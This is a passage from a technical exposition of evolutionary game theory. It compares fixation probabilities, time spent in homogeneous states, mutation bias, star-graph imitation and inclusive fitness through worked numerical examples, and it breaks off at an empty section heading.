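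These results hold in the limit where the mutation rate u goes to zero first and the population size N then grows. The order of the limits matters most in games where each type does better when rare. In the game with payoffs (1, 3, 4, 1), again with fitness equal to payoff, an infinite population would settle at 40 per cent As. In a large finite population, an A mutant that arises in all-B is about three times as fit as the residents, so it often spreads, and the population may stay near 40 per cent As for a very long time before chance makes it homogeneous again. If u is small enough, even this long period is short compared with the wait for the next mutant, so the population is nearly always homogeneous and, for large N, nearly always all-B. If instead u is fixed and N grows, the population spends almost all its time near the mixture. How small u has to be depends heavily on the game and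 on N.

Sandholm shows that in a two-strategy game, the order of the limits stops mattering if a few "committed" agents always play each strategy. Neither strategy can then disappear, so the population never has to wait for a mutation to reintroduce one. Both orders then give the same prediction as letting the population grow first without committed agents. The balance equation for fixation probabilities thus depends on the possibility that a strategy dies out.

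### Replacers

By the balance equation, a population can spend most of its time consisting entirely of a type that reproduces more slowly than its rival. In the ordinary Moran process, an offspring may replace an individual of its own type, which leaves the numbers unchanged. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, study mutants called replacers, whose offspring always replace an individual of the other type if one is within reach. They mention fruit-fly cells that trigger the death of less competitive neighbours, and people who try to persuade only those who disagree with them.

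Let A be a replacer with reproductive rate r and B an ordinary type with rate 1, in a well-mixed population with k As. Every birth among the As removes a B. A birth among the Bs removes an A with probability k/(N − 1). The chance of a rise in k divided by the chance of a fall is therefore r(N − 1)/(N − k), and multiplying over the mixed states gives

ρ_A/ρ_B = [r(N − 1)]^(N−1) / (N − 1)!

For N = 10 and r = 0.6, a lone replacer gains nothing from its special ability because all the others are Bs. The number of As is then 0.6 times as likely to rise as to fall. With nine replacers and one B, it is 5.4 times as likely to rise, because every replacer's offspring replaces the last B. The fixation probability ρ_A is 0.051, about half that of an ordinary neutral mutant, but ρ_B is only 0.0047. Replacers therefore make up the whole population 91 per cent of the time, while an ordinary type reproducing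 at the same rate would do so 1 per cent of the time.

Pecho and colleagues calculate how low r can be before the population spends less than half its time consisting entirely of replacers. The threshold is 0.46 for N = 10 and approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, in large populations, because the geometric mean of the factors (N − 1)/(N − k) approaches e. On a large cycle, where a replacer can choose only between two neighbours, the threshold is 1/2. On a cycle with N = 10 and r = 0.6, the population consists entirely of replacers 72 per cent of the time.

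Once replacers are established, the next mutant may be a replacer too. Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*, find that a replacer with relative reproductive rate r takes over a well-mixed population of replacers with probability

1/(1 + 1/r)^(N−1)

This fixation probability is exponentially small in N even if the invader is fitter. For N = 10 and r = 1.1, it is 0.0030, compared with 0.148 in the ordinary Moran process. They call this outcome "survival of the first".

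The two types still divide the time as they do in the ordinary process. The less fit replacer takes over a population of the fitter type with probability 0.0013, and the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is again r^(N−1), or 2.36. The fitter type makes up the whole population 70 per cent of the time, but each period lasts about fifty times as long as in the ordinary process. In a population of 100, fewer than one fitter mutant in 10^27 would take over. A population of less fit replacers would then outlast any realistic period of observation, so the long-run shares would be of little use for predicting what anyone would see.

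### Three or more strategies

Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem applies to any number of strategies. With K strategies there are K homogeneous states, and the rate of jumps from one to another is the rate at which mutants playing the new strategy arise, multiplied by the fixation probability of such a mutant. This makes the problem much smaller, since a well-mixed population of 100 with five strategies has about 4.6 million possible compositions but only five homogeneous states. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) uses this method to reduce a population of cooperators, defectors and destructive agents to three states.

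With more than two strategies, however, a population may not spend more time in a strategy's homogeneous state than in a rival's, even if selection favours that strategy over the rival. The following jump rates, in arbitrary units, give an example, assuming that all kinds of mutants arise equally often.

| From | To all-A | To all-B | To all-C | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-A | – | 0.1 | 0.5 | 22% |
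| All-B | 0.2 | – | 0.1 | 52% |
| All-C | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 27% |

A is favoured over B because the population jumps from all-B to all-A at twice the rate it jumps back. With only these two strategies, the population would be all-A two thirds of the time. With C present, it spends more than twice as long in all-B as in all-A. C replaces A quickly and B replaces C quickly, so the population soon leaves all-A and often reaches all-B through all-C. It leaves all-B at a total rate of 0.3, compared with 0.6 for each of the other two states.

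The shares follow from Fudenberg and Imhof's formula for three strategies. Write q_BA for the rate of jumps from all-B to all-A, and so on. A's weight is the sum of three products, one for each way in which the other two states can lead to all-A:

q_BA q_CA + q_BA q_CB + q_CA q_BC = 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.13

In the first product, all-B and all-C both lead directly to all-A. In the second, all-C leads to all-A through all-B, and in the third, all-B leads to all-A through all-C. The corresponding weights for B and C are 0.31 and 0.16. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.60 gives the shares in the table.

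With two strategies, every jump out of one homogeneous state leads to the other, so jumps in the two directions are equally frequent in the long run. With three, the population can keep circulating from all-A to all-C to all-B and back to all-A. Pairwise comparisons give the right ranking if there is no net circulation, which requires the product of the jump rates around the loop to be the same in both directions. In the table, the products are 0.001 and 0.05. When each type has a constant fitness in the Moran process and all kinds of mutants are equally common, the two products are equal, and each type's share of time is proportional to its fitness raised to the power N − 1. For fitnesses of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 and N = 10, the shares are about 12, 28 and 61 per cent.

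Under weak selection, it is a strategy's combined record against all the others that counts. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, find that, in a large population with rare mutation, strategy k has more than an equal share of the time if

Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii) > 0

Each term is the margin by which k is favoured over strategy i, and it is negative if i is favoured over k. The strategies are ranked by their sums, as teams in a league might be ranked by total goal difference, and the population spends the most time in the homogeneous state of the top strategy. If A is favoured over B by a margin of 1, B over C by 5 and C over A by 5, the sums are −4 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. This ranking matches the table above, with A last even though it is favoured over B.

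Population size can also change how strategies rank by the time the population spends in each homogeneous state. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with fitness equal to payoff, in which strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2.5 and 4 against themselves. Strategy 1 earns 1 against strategy 2 and 2 against strategy 3, while strategies 2 and 3 each earn only 0.1 against strategy 1. In a population of ten, everyone plays strategy 1 for 72 per cent of the time and strategy 3 for 22 per cent. In a population of fifty, these shares are 8 and 92 per cent.

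As mutation becomes rare, interactions among three strategies stop affecting the share of time spent in each homogeneous state. A third strategy can enter only if a second mutation occurs during a contest, and the chance of that goes to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with three languages, using payoffs that measure how well two speakers communicate. Speakers of languages 2 and 3 understand each other well. Speakers of language 1 understand only each other, but they do so best of all, with a payoff of 10 compared with 9 and 8. In the replicator equation, language 2 wins from the most starting mixtures, 35 per cent compared with 31 per cent for language 1. In a large finite population with rare mutation, however, language 1 is selected. Speakers of languages 2 and 3 gain nothing against language 1 from understanding each other, because a lone speaker of either language who arises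 among speakers of language 1 has no speakers of the other to talk to.

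## When mutants of the two types do not arise equally often

The ratio of times, m_A ρ_A/(m_B ρ_B), reduces to ρ_A/ρ_B only if mutants of both types arise equally often. If m_A and m_B differ, making mutation rarer does not remove the factor m_A/m_B, because both rates shrink in proportion.

### Biased mutation

Mutation may produce one type more often than the other. Many changes can disable a gene but few can repair it, so mutation usually breaks working genes more often than it repairs broken ones. Allen and McAvoy describe such a bias by the probability ν that a mutation produces type A. If nothing else differs, the ratio of times is then ρ_A/ρ_B multiplied by ν/(1 − ν).

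In the Moran process with ten individuals and a ten per cent advantage for A, ρ_A/ρ_B is 2.36. If four mutations in five produce a B, the ratio of time spent all-A to time spent all-B falls to 2.36/4, or 0.59. The population is then all-A only 37 per cent of the time, so B predominates even though A is fitter. If the types were equally fit, the population would be all-A 20 per cent of the time, so A's advantage nearly doubles its share.

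Allen and McAvoy therefore compare A's share with the share that mutation alone would produce, instead of with one half. They prove that A's share exceeds this baseline if and only if ρ_A > ρ_B, so for a given model it does so at every value of ν or at none.

A mutation bias matters most when selection is weak or the population is small. With the same ten per cent advantage for A, B mutations would have to be 16 times as common as A mutations to cancel the effect of selection in a population of 30, and about 12,500 times as common in a population of 100. In the earlier stag hunt with N = 100 and δ = 0.001, ρ_A is 5 per cent higher than ρ_B, so a 5 per cent excess of mutations towards hare hunting is enough to cancel the difference.

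The bias does not change the relative frequency of the two kinds of contest. A and B take over equally often in the long run, so ρ_A/ρ_B B mutants arise for every A mutant, whatever the value of ν. If A mutations become rarer, the population stays all-B for longer, and the extra time makes up for the lower rate. Allen and McAvoy prove more generally that, when mutation is rare, ν does not affect how the time spent in mixed states is divided among them.

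### Different birth rates

Even without a mutation bias, one homogeneous population may produce more mutants than the other because it has more births. If population size is fixed, its members also die sooner. The Moran process rules this out because exactly one birth occurs per step.

Let B_A and B_B be the expected numbers of births per step in the all-A and all-B populations. If each newborn mutates with the same probability, an all-A population produces B mutants at a rate proportional to B_A. Allen and Tarnita show that A then holds more of the time if and only if

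ρ_A/B_A > ρ_B/B_B

Suppose ρ_A = 0.12, ρ_B = 0.10, B_A = 1.5 and B_B = 1, and one newborn in a million is a mutant of the other type. An all-A population produces 1.5 mutants of type B per million steps, and each takes over with probability 0.10, so the population stays all-A for 6.7 million steps on average. An all-B population produces one mutant of type A per million steps, which takes over with probability 0.12, so the population stays all-B for 8.3 million steps on average. A has the higher fixation probability, but the population is all-A only 44 per cent of the time.

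The result changes if we measure time in births. An all-A period contains 10 million births on average and an all-B period 8.3 million, so 55 per cent of births take place in all-A populations, which is the share given by ρ_A/ρ_B. This ratio also gives the correct share of ordinary time if living individuals mutate at a constant rate, as they might under radiation, because a higher birth rate then produces no extra mutants.

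### Imitation on a star

In a game, payoffs can change both how often mutants arise and where. Maciejewski and colleagues study this on a star with n leaves. On average, each individual starts one interaction per round with a random neighbour, so the hub takes part in n + 1 interactions and each leaf in 1 + 1/n. An individual's payoff is either the total ("accumulated") or the average from its interactions.

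Strategies spread by the pairwise comparison rule described earlier, with intensity δ, except that each individual compares itself only with a random neighbour. The copier occasionally makes a mistake and adopts the other strategy, so mutants arise in proportion to the number of copying events.

In the donation game, with payoffs scaled so that b − c = 1, everyone in an all-defector population earns nothing, so each comparison leads to copying with probability 1/2. In an all-cooperator population with ten leaves and accumulated payoffs, the hub earns 11 and each leaf 1.1. With δ = 0.1, a leaf copies the hub with probability 0.73, and the hub copies a leaf with probability 0.27. Leaves make most comparisons, so copying occurs in 69 per cent of steps instead of 50, and defector mutants arise 1.375 times as often in the all-cooperator population as cooperator mutants do in the all-defector population.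 With 100 leaves the factor is 1.98, close to its maximum of 2.

The location of the mutants changes too. With ten leaves, 9.1 per cent of new cooperators arise at the hub, compared with 3.6 per cent of new defectors. This puts defectors at a disadvantage, because under imitation the hub is by far the best place to start. With no payoff differences, a mutant at the hub takes over with probability 1/2, and a mutant at a leaf with probability 1/(2n).

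Neither effect occurs if payoffs are averaged or if everyone has the same number of neighbours, because all members of a homogeneous population then have the same expected payoff. Under birth-death updating on a star, accumulated payoffs can change where mutants arise but not how often, because each step has exactly one birth.

### The corrected tests

Maciejewski and colleagues replace ρ_A > ρ_B with m_A ρ_A > m_B ρ_B, so that A has the advantage if the population spends more time in all-A than in all-B. For weak selection on large stars, they find that cooperators have the advantage if b/c > 3 when payoffs accumulate, but never when payoffs are averaged. With averaging, a cooperating leaf still bears the full cost c but raises the hub's payoff by only b/n, because the hub averages over all its partners.

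With accumulated payoffs, their formulas require only b/c > 2 for ρ_A to exceed ρ_B. For b/c = 2.5 and δN = 0.06, a lone cooperator is about 2 per cent more likely to take over than a lone defector. But defectors arise 3 per cent more often, so the population spends slightly more time made up entirely of defectors than entirely of cooperators.

Defectors do not gain overall from the change in mutant supply. Compared with neutral drift, the hub becomes less likely to copy a leaf by exactly the amount that each leaf becomes more likely to copy the hub. A neutral mutant at the hub has the same chance of fixation as neutral mutants occupying all the leaves, so the loss at the hub cancels the gain at the leaves. The threshold would also be 3 if mutants of both types arose equally often and uniformly over the star. Comparing the fixation probabilities alone gives 2 because ρ_B reflects the poorer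 starting positions of defector mutants but not their greater number.

The neutral value needs a similar correction. With accumulated payoffs, even a resident-type newcomer's chance of becoming the common ancestor depends on what residents earn. Maciejewski and colleagues use this chance as the standard for a mutant, comparing a new defector among cooperators with a new cooperator in the same population, and a new cooperator among defectors with a new defector there.

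In the all-cooperator population with ten leaves and δ = 0.1, the hub's occupant becomes the common ancestor with probability 0.73, and each leaf's occupant does so with probability 0.027. Most newcomers start at leaves, so a newcomer's average probability is 0.052, well below 1/11 (0.091). For b/c = 2.5 on a large star with δN = 0.06, the four probabilities are as follows.

| Newcomer | Population | Chance of becoming the common ancestor, as a multiple of 1/N |
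|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Defectors | 0.995 |
| Defector | Defectors | 1.000 |
| Defector | Cooperators | 0.975 |
| Cooperator | Cooperators | 0.970 |

Selection would appear to oppose both mutants if their fixation probabilities were compared with 1/N. When each is compared with the fixation probability of a resident newcomer instead, selection favours defectors replacing cooperators but not cooperators replacing defectors. Comparing m_A ρ_A with m_B ρ_B gives the same result, and the result of both comparisons changes at b/c = 3.

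The result for large stars assumes weak selection, with δN small. Under strong selection, the near doubling of mutant supply depends on defectors earning nothing from each other. Setting that payoff to zero matters on a star with accumulated payoffs, although Maciejewski and colleagues regard it as a harmless choice of scale. If every interaction gave both players an extra 5, the hub would also earn far more than the leaves in an all-defector population. Leaves would then nearly always copy the hub in both homogeneous populations, and mutants of the two types would arise almost equally often. The extra payoff makes no difference to first order in δ, so the threshold of 3 is unaffected.

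### Populations of different sizes

Payoffs may also determine population size. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* analyses a model in which individuals reproduce and die at fixed rates and can also die in encounters with competitors. The higher an individual's payoff against an opponent, the lower its risk of dying in the encounter. A homogeneous population fluctuates around a size proportional to its own payoff, a_AA for all-A and a_BB for all-B. With the paper's simulation parameters, these sizes are about 50a_AA and 50a_BB.

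Suppose a_AA = 2 and a_BB = 1, so an all-A population has about 100 members and an all-B population about 50. If each newborn mutates with the same probability, the larger population produces twice as many mutants. A neutral mutant's chance of taking over equals its initial share of the population, which is 1/100 for a B among As and 1/50 for an A among Bs. The two effects cancel under neutral drift, when each population is replaced at the same rate.

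Write N_A and N_B for the sizes of the all-A and all-B populations. With selection, the ratio of times becomes

(time in all-A) / (time in all-B) = N_B ρ_A / (N_A ρ_B)

We should therefore divide each fixation probability by its own neutral value before comparing them. If ρ_A were 0.03 and ρ_B 0.02, comparing them directly would favour A. But ρ_A would be 1.5 times its neutral value and ρ_B twice its own, so the population would be all-A only 43 per cent of the time.

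Selection can favour a mutant that leaves the population smaller once it has replaced the residents. In the model with fluctuating population size, weak selection raises a lone A's fixation probability above its neutral value if a_AB > a_BB, which can hold even when a_AA < a_BB.

The condition a_AB > a_BB does not include a_AA or a_BA, and the paper concludes from this that the one-third law fails when population size varies. The evidence is weak because the calculation does not cover games in which the two rules would disagree. Its approximation requires either that the mixed equilibrium is close to one half or that switching strategy changes a player's payoff by nearly the same amount against either opponent, and in both cases the one-third law gives the same answer as a_AB > a_BB.

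Fluctuating size also complicates the balance equation, because a population that can shrink by chance eventually dies out, and mutation cannot bring it back. The long-run shares of time therefore describe only the period before extinction, and they are informative only if the population is likely to switch between all-A and all-B many times before then. A type that supports a larger population may also postpone extinction, and neither fixation probability measures this advantage.

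### The neutral share as a baseline

If mutants of the two types arise in different places, ρ_A and ρ_B can differ even without selection. Suppose that on the eight-leaf star with birth-death updating, A mutants arise only at leaves, B mutants arise only at the hub, and both arise equally often. Under neutral drift, an A mutant takes over with probability 8/65 and a B mutant with probability 1/65, so the population is all-A 89 per cent of the time. If A is ten per cent less fit than B, ρ_A falls to 0.058 and ρ_B rises to 0.030. A still has the higher fixation probability, and the population is all-A 66 per cent of the time.

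In their work on weak selection, McAvoy and Allen solve this problem by comparing A's share with its neutral share instead of with one half. By their definition, weak selection favours A over B if, for every sufficiently small δ > 0, the population spends a larger share of its time in all-A than it does when δ = 0. In terms of fixation probabilities, the condition is

ρ_A/ρ_B > ρ_A°/ρ_B°

where the small circles mark the values under neutral drift. In the example, A's disadvantage lowers its share from 89 to 66 per cent, so the same comparison shows that selection favours B. If neutral mutants of both types arise at each position with the same probability, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition reduces to ρ_A > ρ_B.

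McAvoy and Allen assume that both homogeneous populations produce mutants with the same probability u per step. Their formula therefore corrects for where mutants arise but not for how often they arise. The idea of a neutral share extends to differences in frequency if we multiply each fixation probability in the condition by the corresponding mutant supply, m_A or m_B.

### Does mutant supply count as selection?

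The extended definition and Allen and McAvoy's earlier baseline can lead to opposite conclusions. In the example with birth rates of 1.5 and 1, A's share is 44 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if the types did not differ, so by the extended definition selection works against A. Allen and McAvoy instead compare A's share with what it would be if the birth rates stayed the same but the fixation probabilities were equal. That share is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, so by their standard selection favours A.

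Both approaches include a built-in mutation bias in the baseline. They differ only in how they handle an imbalance in mutant supply that the types themselves cause.

One reason to exclude these differences is that selection requires competition, and a homogeneous population contains no competitors. Allen and Tarnita consider a type that has the same fitness as its rival but replaces itself more often. More of its offspring mutate into the rival type than the other way round, so it becomes the rarer type in the long run. They conclude that the direction of selection may differ from the direction of evolution.

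The argument for including differences in how often mutants arise is that they result from heritable behaviour. On the star, cooperation gives the hub a high payoff, so the leaves copy it more often and make more copying errors. The resulting increase in defector mutants is as much a consequence of the payoffs as success in a contest is. Anyone predicting which strategy an observer is likely to find has to take this increase into account.

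It seems better to reserve "selection" for the contests, because the effect of mutant supply depends on an assumption about mutation that is unrelated to the game. If mistakes occurred at a fixed rate per individual instead of per copying event, the extra defectors on the star would disappear. But ρ_A > ρ_B does not always isolate the contests, since payoffs can also affect the starting positions over which each fixation probability is averaged. Removing mutant supply consistently would require using the starting positions that mutants would have under neutral drift. On the large star, this raises the threshold from 2 to 3, the same as for time spent. In the birth-rate example, if starting positions are unaffected, A still wins the contests and B still holds the population for more of the time.

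## Average frequency, one-step selection and inclusive fitness

Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B is one of several tests of which type selection favours. A second measures how common A is on average over a very long time, and a third checks whether selection raises A's share from one step to the next. A fourth, inclusive fitness, adds up the effects of an individual's behaviour on everyone's reproduction, giving more weight to relatives. The second and third tests agree with the comparison of fixation probabilities in any population structure when mutation is rare, but inclusive fitness sometimes gives a different result.

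### Average frequency

Let x(s) be A's share of the population in state s, and π_s the share of time spent in that state over the long run. A's average frequency is

⟨x⟩ = Σ_s π_s x(s)

*Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) defines selection as favouring A if the average frequency of A, ⟨x⟩, is higher than it would be under neutral drift. Under neutral drift, ⟨x⟩ equals ν, the probability that a mutation produces an A, which is 1/2 if mutation is unbiased.

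The test applies at any mutation rate above zero. As mutation becomes rare, ⟨x⟩ approaches the share of time the population spends in the all-A state. By the balance equation, the test is then equivalent to ρ_A > ρ_B, provided that both homogeneous populations have the same number of births per step.

### Selection in a single step

Let x_i be 1 if the individual at position i is an A and 0 otherwise. Write g_i for its expected number of offspring in the next step and d_i for its chance of dying. The expected change in A's share due to selection is

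Δ_sel = (1/N) Σ_i x_i (g_i − d_i)

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with ten players, a lone cooperator has fitness 4.2 and each defector has fitness 5.2. The cooperator has an 8.2 per cent chance of being the next parent and a 10 per cent chance of dying, so the expected number of cooperators falls by 0.018.

The sign of Δ_sel can differ between states. In the stag hunt, it is negative when stag hunters are rare and positive when they are common, so deciding whether selection favours them overall requires averaging Δ_sel over states. Weighting the states by the stationary distribution works poorly when mutation is rare, because the population is then homogeneous nearly all the time and selection changes nothing in a homogeneous population. The average therefore goes to zero as the mutation rate does.

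Allen and Tarnita therefore average over mixed states only. They take the stationary distribution, condition on both types being present, and then let the mutation rate u go to zero:

π*_s = lim_{u→0} π_s / (1 − π_all-A − π_all-B)

They also show how to calculate this rare-mutation distribution over mixed states without taking a limit. They run the process without mutation and, whenever one type takes over, immediately introduce a single mutant of the other type, placed according to its mutant-appearance distribution. The share of steps spent in each mixed state s is then π*_s.

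On the three-vertex line, with birth-death updating and equal fitness, two thirds of new mutants arise at the centre. Yet the population has a single A at the centre for only 1/12 of the time it spends in mixed states, compared with 5/12 for a single A at an end. A single A at the centre either spreads or dies out in the next step, whereas one at an end often does neither.

In the Moran process under neutral drift, the time a population spends with j As, while both strategies are present, is proportional to 1/[j(N − j)]. A population of ten spends 2.8 times as long with one A as with five. Under weak selection, Δ_sel is proportional to j(N − j) times the payoff difference, so for the same payoff difference selection acts 2.8 times as fast with five As as with one. The two factors cancel, so every mixed state's payoff difference counts equally, as it does in the formula for ρ_A − ρ_B.

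The agreement holds for any structure and any strength of selection, and we can see why by following one contest after another. A contest that begins with an A mutant starts with A's share at 1/N. It ends at 1 with probability ρ_A and at 0 otherwise, so the average change is ρ_A − 1/N. A contest that begins with a B mutant starts with A's share at 1 − 1/N and ends on average at 1 − ρ_B, a change of 1/N − ρ_B. Since takeovers alternate, there are ρ_B contests of the first kind for every ρ_A of the second. Weighting the changes accordingly gives

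ρ_B(ρ_A − 1/N) + ρ_A(1/N − ρ_B) = (ρ_A − ρ_B)/N

The average of Δ_sel over mixed states therefore has the same sign as ρ_A − ρ_B. Dividing ρ_A − ρ_B by ρ_A + ρ_B gives the average change per contest. In the prisoner's dilemma, where ρ_B is 5.24 times ρ_A, cooperators lose an average of 0.68 individuals per contest.

Allen and Tarnita prove that these three conditions are equivalent when mutation is unbiased and the number of births is the same in every state:

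- ρ_A > ρ_B
- A's average frequency tends to a limit above 1/2 as u goes to zero
- the average of Δ_sel over the rare-mutation distribution is positive

Allen and McAvoy extend the equivalence to biased mutation and unequal birth rates, using the adjusted baseline for A's frequency from the previous section. The first and third conditions need no adjustment, because the argument from contests does not depend on how long each mutant takes to appear.

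It is tempting to simplify the third test by comparing the average fitness of As with that of Bs. Allen and Tarnita show that this can give the wrong answer. If w_A and w_B are the average fitnesses of the two types in a given state, where an individual's fitness is 1 + g_i − d_i, then

Δ_sel = x(1 − x)(w_A − w_B)

This has the same form as the replicator equation. A fitness difference has the most effect when the types are equally common, so an average that omits the factor x(1 − x) gives too much weight to states in which one type is nearly extinct.

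### When mutation is not rare

At higher mutation rates, newborns also mutate during contests, and the frequency test can then disagree with the other two. Over the long run A's share has no trend, so any average gain from selection must equal the average loss through mutation. With unbiased mutation,

⟨Δ_sel⟩ = (u/N) ⟨Σ_i g_i (x_i − 1/2)⟩

where both averages are over the stationary distribution. If As and Bs had equally many offspring in every state, the right-hand side would be positive exactly when ⟨x⟩ is above 1/2. A type with more births than its rival also has more newborns that can mutate, and so loses more through mutation.

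The previous section mentioned a type that has the same fitness as its rival but replaces itself more often. Consider a population of two, with one birth and one death per step. When one individual is an A and the other a B, the A's offspring replaces the A with probability 0.6, and the B's offspring replaces the B with probability 0.2. Each type's offspring replaces the other type with probability 0.1. In each step, the A reproduces with probability 0.7 and dies with probability 0.7, and the B does each with probability 0.3. Selection therefore changes neither type's expected share, and ρ_A and ρ_B are both 1/2.

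With mutation, a newborn that takes the A's place may be a B, which makes the population all-B. This happens three times as often as the reverse. At a mutation rate of u = 0.1, the population is all-A 37.5 per cent of the time, all-B 44.6 per cent and mixed for the rest, so A's average frequency is 46.4 per cent. It falls to 41.7 per cent at u = 0.5 and rises to 49.5 per cent at u = 0.01. B is more common at every mutation rate above zero, although neither type has an advantage in fitness or fixation probability.

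### Inclusive fitness

W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964 to explain how costly help to others can evolve. The inclusive fitness effect of a behaviour is

W = Σ_i e_i R_i

where e_i is the behaviour's effect on the fitness of individual i and R_i is the actor's relatedness to that individual. *Hamilton's inclusive fitness in finite structured populations* (2014) derives the best-known case, in which only the actor and one partner are affected. If the actor pays c and the partner gains b, then W = bR − c, and the test favours helping if bR > c.

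On a graph there are usually further effects, because an extra offspring must take somebody's place. Suppose an actor at i raises by e the chance that an offspring from j replaces the occupant of k. The actor's genes gain if the new offspring carries them and lose if the displaced individual did. Tarnita and Taylor (2014), in *Measures of Relative Fitness of Social Behaviors in Finite Structured Population Models*, write the contribution as

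e v_k (G_ij − G_ik)

Here G_ij is the probability that the individuals at i and j are identical by descent, meaning that they share an ancestor and no mutation has occurred on either line of descent from it. The weight v_k is the reproductive value of position k.

The average of Δ_sel depends on how often each state occurs under selection, which is hard to work out even in simple models. This method is popular because it avoids that calculation. It uses the probabilities G_ij instead, which refer to neutral drift and come from a small set of linear equations. When selection is weak, mutation is rare and payoffs are additive, as in the donation game, W is proportional to the average change in A's share due to selection. Here each A is weighted by reproductive value, and the average is taken over neutral state frequencies.

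The weights are needed because the unweighted share can change even without selection, as on the eight-leaf star. Selection can make the states in which this happens more or less frequent, and calculating the average change with neutral state frequencies omits that effect. Weighting by reproductive value removes the problem, which does not arise on vertex-transitive graphs.

### The three-vertex star

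Tarnita and Taylor test the method on the same three-vertex line, a star with a hub and two leaves, which is the smallest graph whose positions differ. Individuals play the donation game with their neighbours and add up the payoffs, and reproduction follows birth-death updating.

To find the relatedness of two individuals, we trace their ancestors back until the two lines meet. On average, the two lines together pass through 7/3 births for a hub and a leaf, and 10/3 births for the two leaves. Each birth carries a chance u of mutation, so for small u the probabilities of identity by descent are 1 − 7u/3 and 1 − 10u/3. Only the ratio of reproductive values matters, so we set them to 1 for the hub and 2 for a leaf. The table lists each effect of cooperating in units of u, without a common positive factor.

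| Cooperator | Effect on births | Who loses or keeps a place | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Each leaf gains b | The hub itself is displaced more often | −14b/3 |
| Hub | The hub loses 2c | The leaves keep their places more often | −28c/3 |
| One leaf | The hub gains b | Half the extra offspring displace the cooperator | −7b/3 |
| One leaf | The hub gains b | Half the extra offspring displace the other leaf | +b |
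| One leaf | The leaf loses c | The hub keeps its place more often | −7c/3 |

Only the fourth effect is positive. A leaf that helps the hub can benefit when the hub's offspring displaces the other leaf, to which the cooperator is less closely related. Adding the hub's contributions to twice those of a leaf gives (2/3)(−11b − 21c), so by this test selection favours cooperation if

−11b − 21c > 0

For the fixation comparison, we need each mutant's chance of taking over from each position, and the probability that it arises there. To first order in the selection intensity δ, these are:

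| New mutant | Fixation probability from the hub | Fixation probability from a leaf | Chance of arising at one of the leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1/5 − δ(14b + 36c)/75 | 2/5 − δ(18b + 42c)/75 | 1/3 |
| Defector | 1/5 + δ(26b + 24c)/75 | 2/5 + δ(12b + 48c)/75 | 1/3 + 2δ(b − c)/9 |

Averaging over starting positions gives ρ_A − ρ_B = (8δ/45)(−3b − 5c). By this test, selection favours cooperation if

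−3b − 5c > 0

Neither condition can hold when b and c are positive, so cooperation fails both tests here. But the tests can give different results for other behaviours. Suppose an A harms each neighbour by 1.8 at a cost of 1 to itself, so that b = −1.8 and c = 1. Then −3b − 5c is 0.4 and −11b − 21c is −1.2. Type A has the higher fixation probability and, when mutation is rare, makes up the whole population more than half the time, but its inclusive fitness effect is negative.

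### Why the conditions differ

The discrepancy comes from the last column of the second table. In an all-defector population everyone earns nothing, and a third of new cooperators arise at leaves. In an all-cooperator population the hub earns 2(b − c) and each leaf earns b − c. The hub therefore reproduces more often than under neutral drift. Its offspring always land on leaves, which are the better starting positions, so more than a third of new defectors arise there. Replacing the last entry in the table with 1/3 changes the difference between the fixation probabilities to (2δ/45)(−11b − 21c), which gives exactly the inclusive fitness condition.

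Tarnita and Taylor correct the test by requiring W to exceed an extra term, the difference that selection makes to the average reproductive value of newborns in the all-A population, minus the same quantity for the all-B population. On the three-vertex star the corrected condition is

−11b − 21c > b − c

which simplifies to −3b − 5c > 0.

This term matters even though it takes effect only when a newborn mutates. Mutation is rare, but Taylor (2017), in *Inclusive fitness in finite populations*, points out that selection can act only in mixed states, which are equally rare. Both effects are proportional to u. Taylor separates the long-run average change on this star into four parts, which must add up to zero. The table gives them in units of 1/81 for A's share and 1/45 for the share weighted by reproductive value, again leaving out a common factor.

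| Part of the average change | A's share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Selection within mixed states, at neutral state frequencies | −44b − 94c | −22b − 42c |
| Selection's effect on how often each mixed state occurs | −10b + 4c | 0 |
| Selection's effect on where newborns land in homogeneous populations | 0 | −2b + 2c |
| Mutation in homogeneous populations, given the new shares of all-A and all-B | 54b + 90c | 24b + 40c |

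The first row is the inclusive fitness effect, calculated without and with reproductive values. The test without reproductive values omits the second row, which is hard to calculate. Using reproductive values removes the second row but creates the third, because a birth then counts for more if the offspring lands on a leaf.

The argument from contests shows what the weighted inclusive fitness effect measures. Let V_A be the average reproductive value of the positions where A mutants arise, with all reproductive values scaled to add up to 1, and define V_B likewise. A contest that begins with an A mutant changes A's weighted share by ρ_A − V_A on average, and one that begins with a B mutant changes it by V_B − ρ_B. Weighting the two kinds of contest as before gives

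ρ_B(ρ_A − V_A) + ρ_A(V_B − ρ_B) = ρ_A V_B − ρ_B V_A

which is positive if ρ_A/V_A > ρ_B/V_B. Each V is the fixation probability that a neutral mutant would have from the same starting positions. Under weak selection, then, inclusive fitness compares how well the two types do in contests after allowing for where they start. In the example of the harmful type, selection lowers A's fixation probability by 0.139δ relative to a neutral mutant from the same positions, and B's by only 0.085δ. After allowing for starting positions, B therefore does better on average, but more of its mutants arise at the hub, where a mutant is less likely to take over.

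This is the narrower sense of "selection" recommended in the previous section, and on the star, inclusive fitness captures it better than ρ_A > ρ_B does. Predicting which type will make up the whole population for more of the time requires the extra term, because the actual starting positions matter.

Under death-birth updating, the extra term vanishes on every graph if payoffs affect reproduction but not survival. Each individual then dies with probability 1/N, so newborns, and hence mutants, are equally likely to arise at every position in both homogeneous populations. On the three-vertex star, both tests become −c > 0. The only competition is between the two leaves to replace the hub when it dies, and because the hub is their only partner, both receive the same benefit, if any, from it.

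The term is also zero under birth-death updating if individuals average their payoffs instead of adding them up, because payoffs then do not affect where mutants arise.

### What the equivalence proofs assumed

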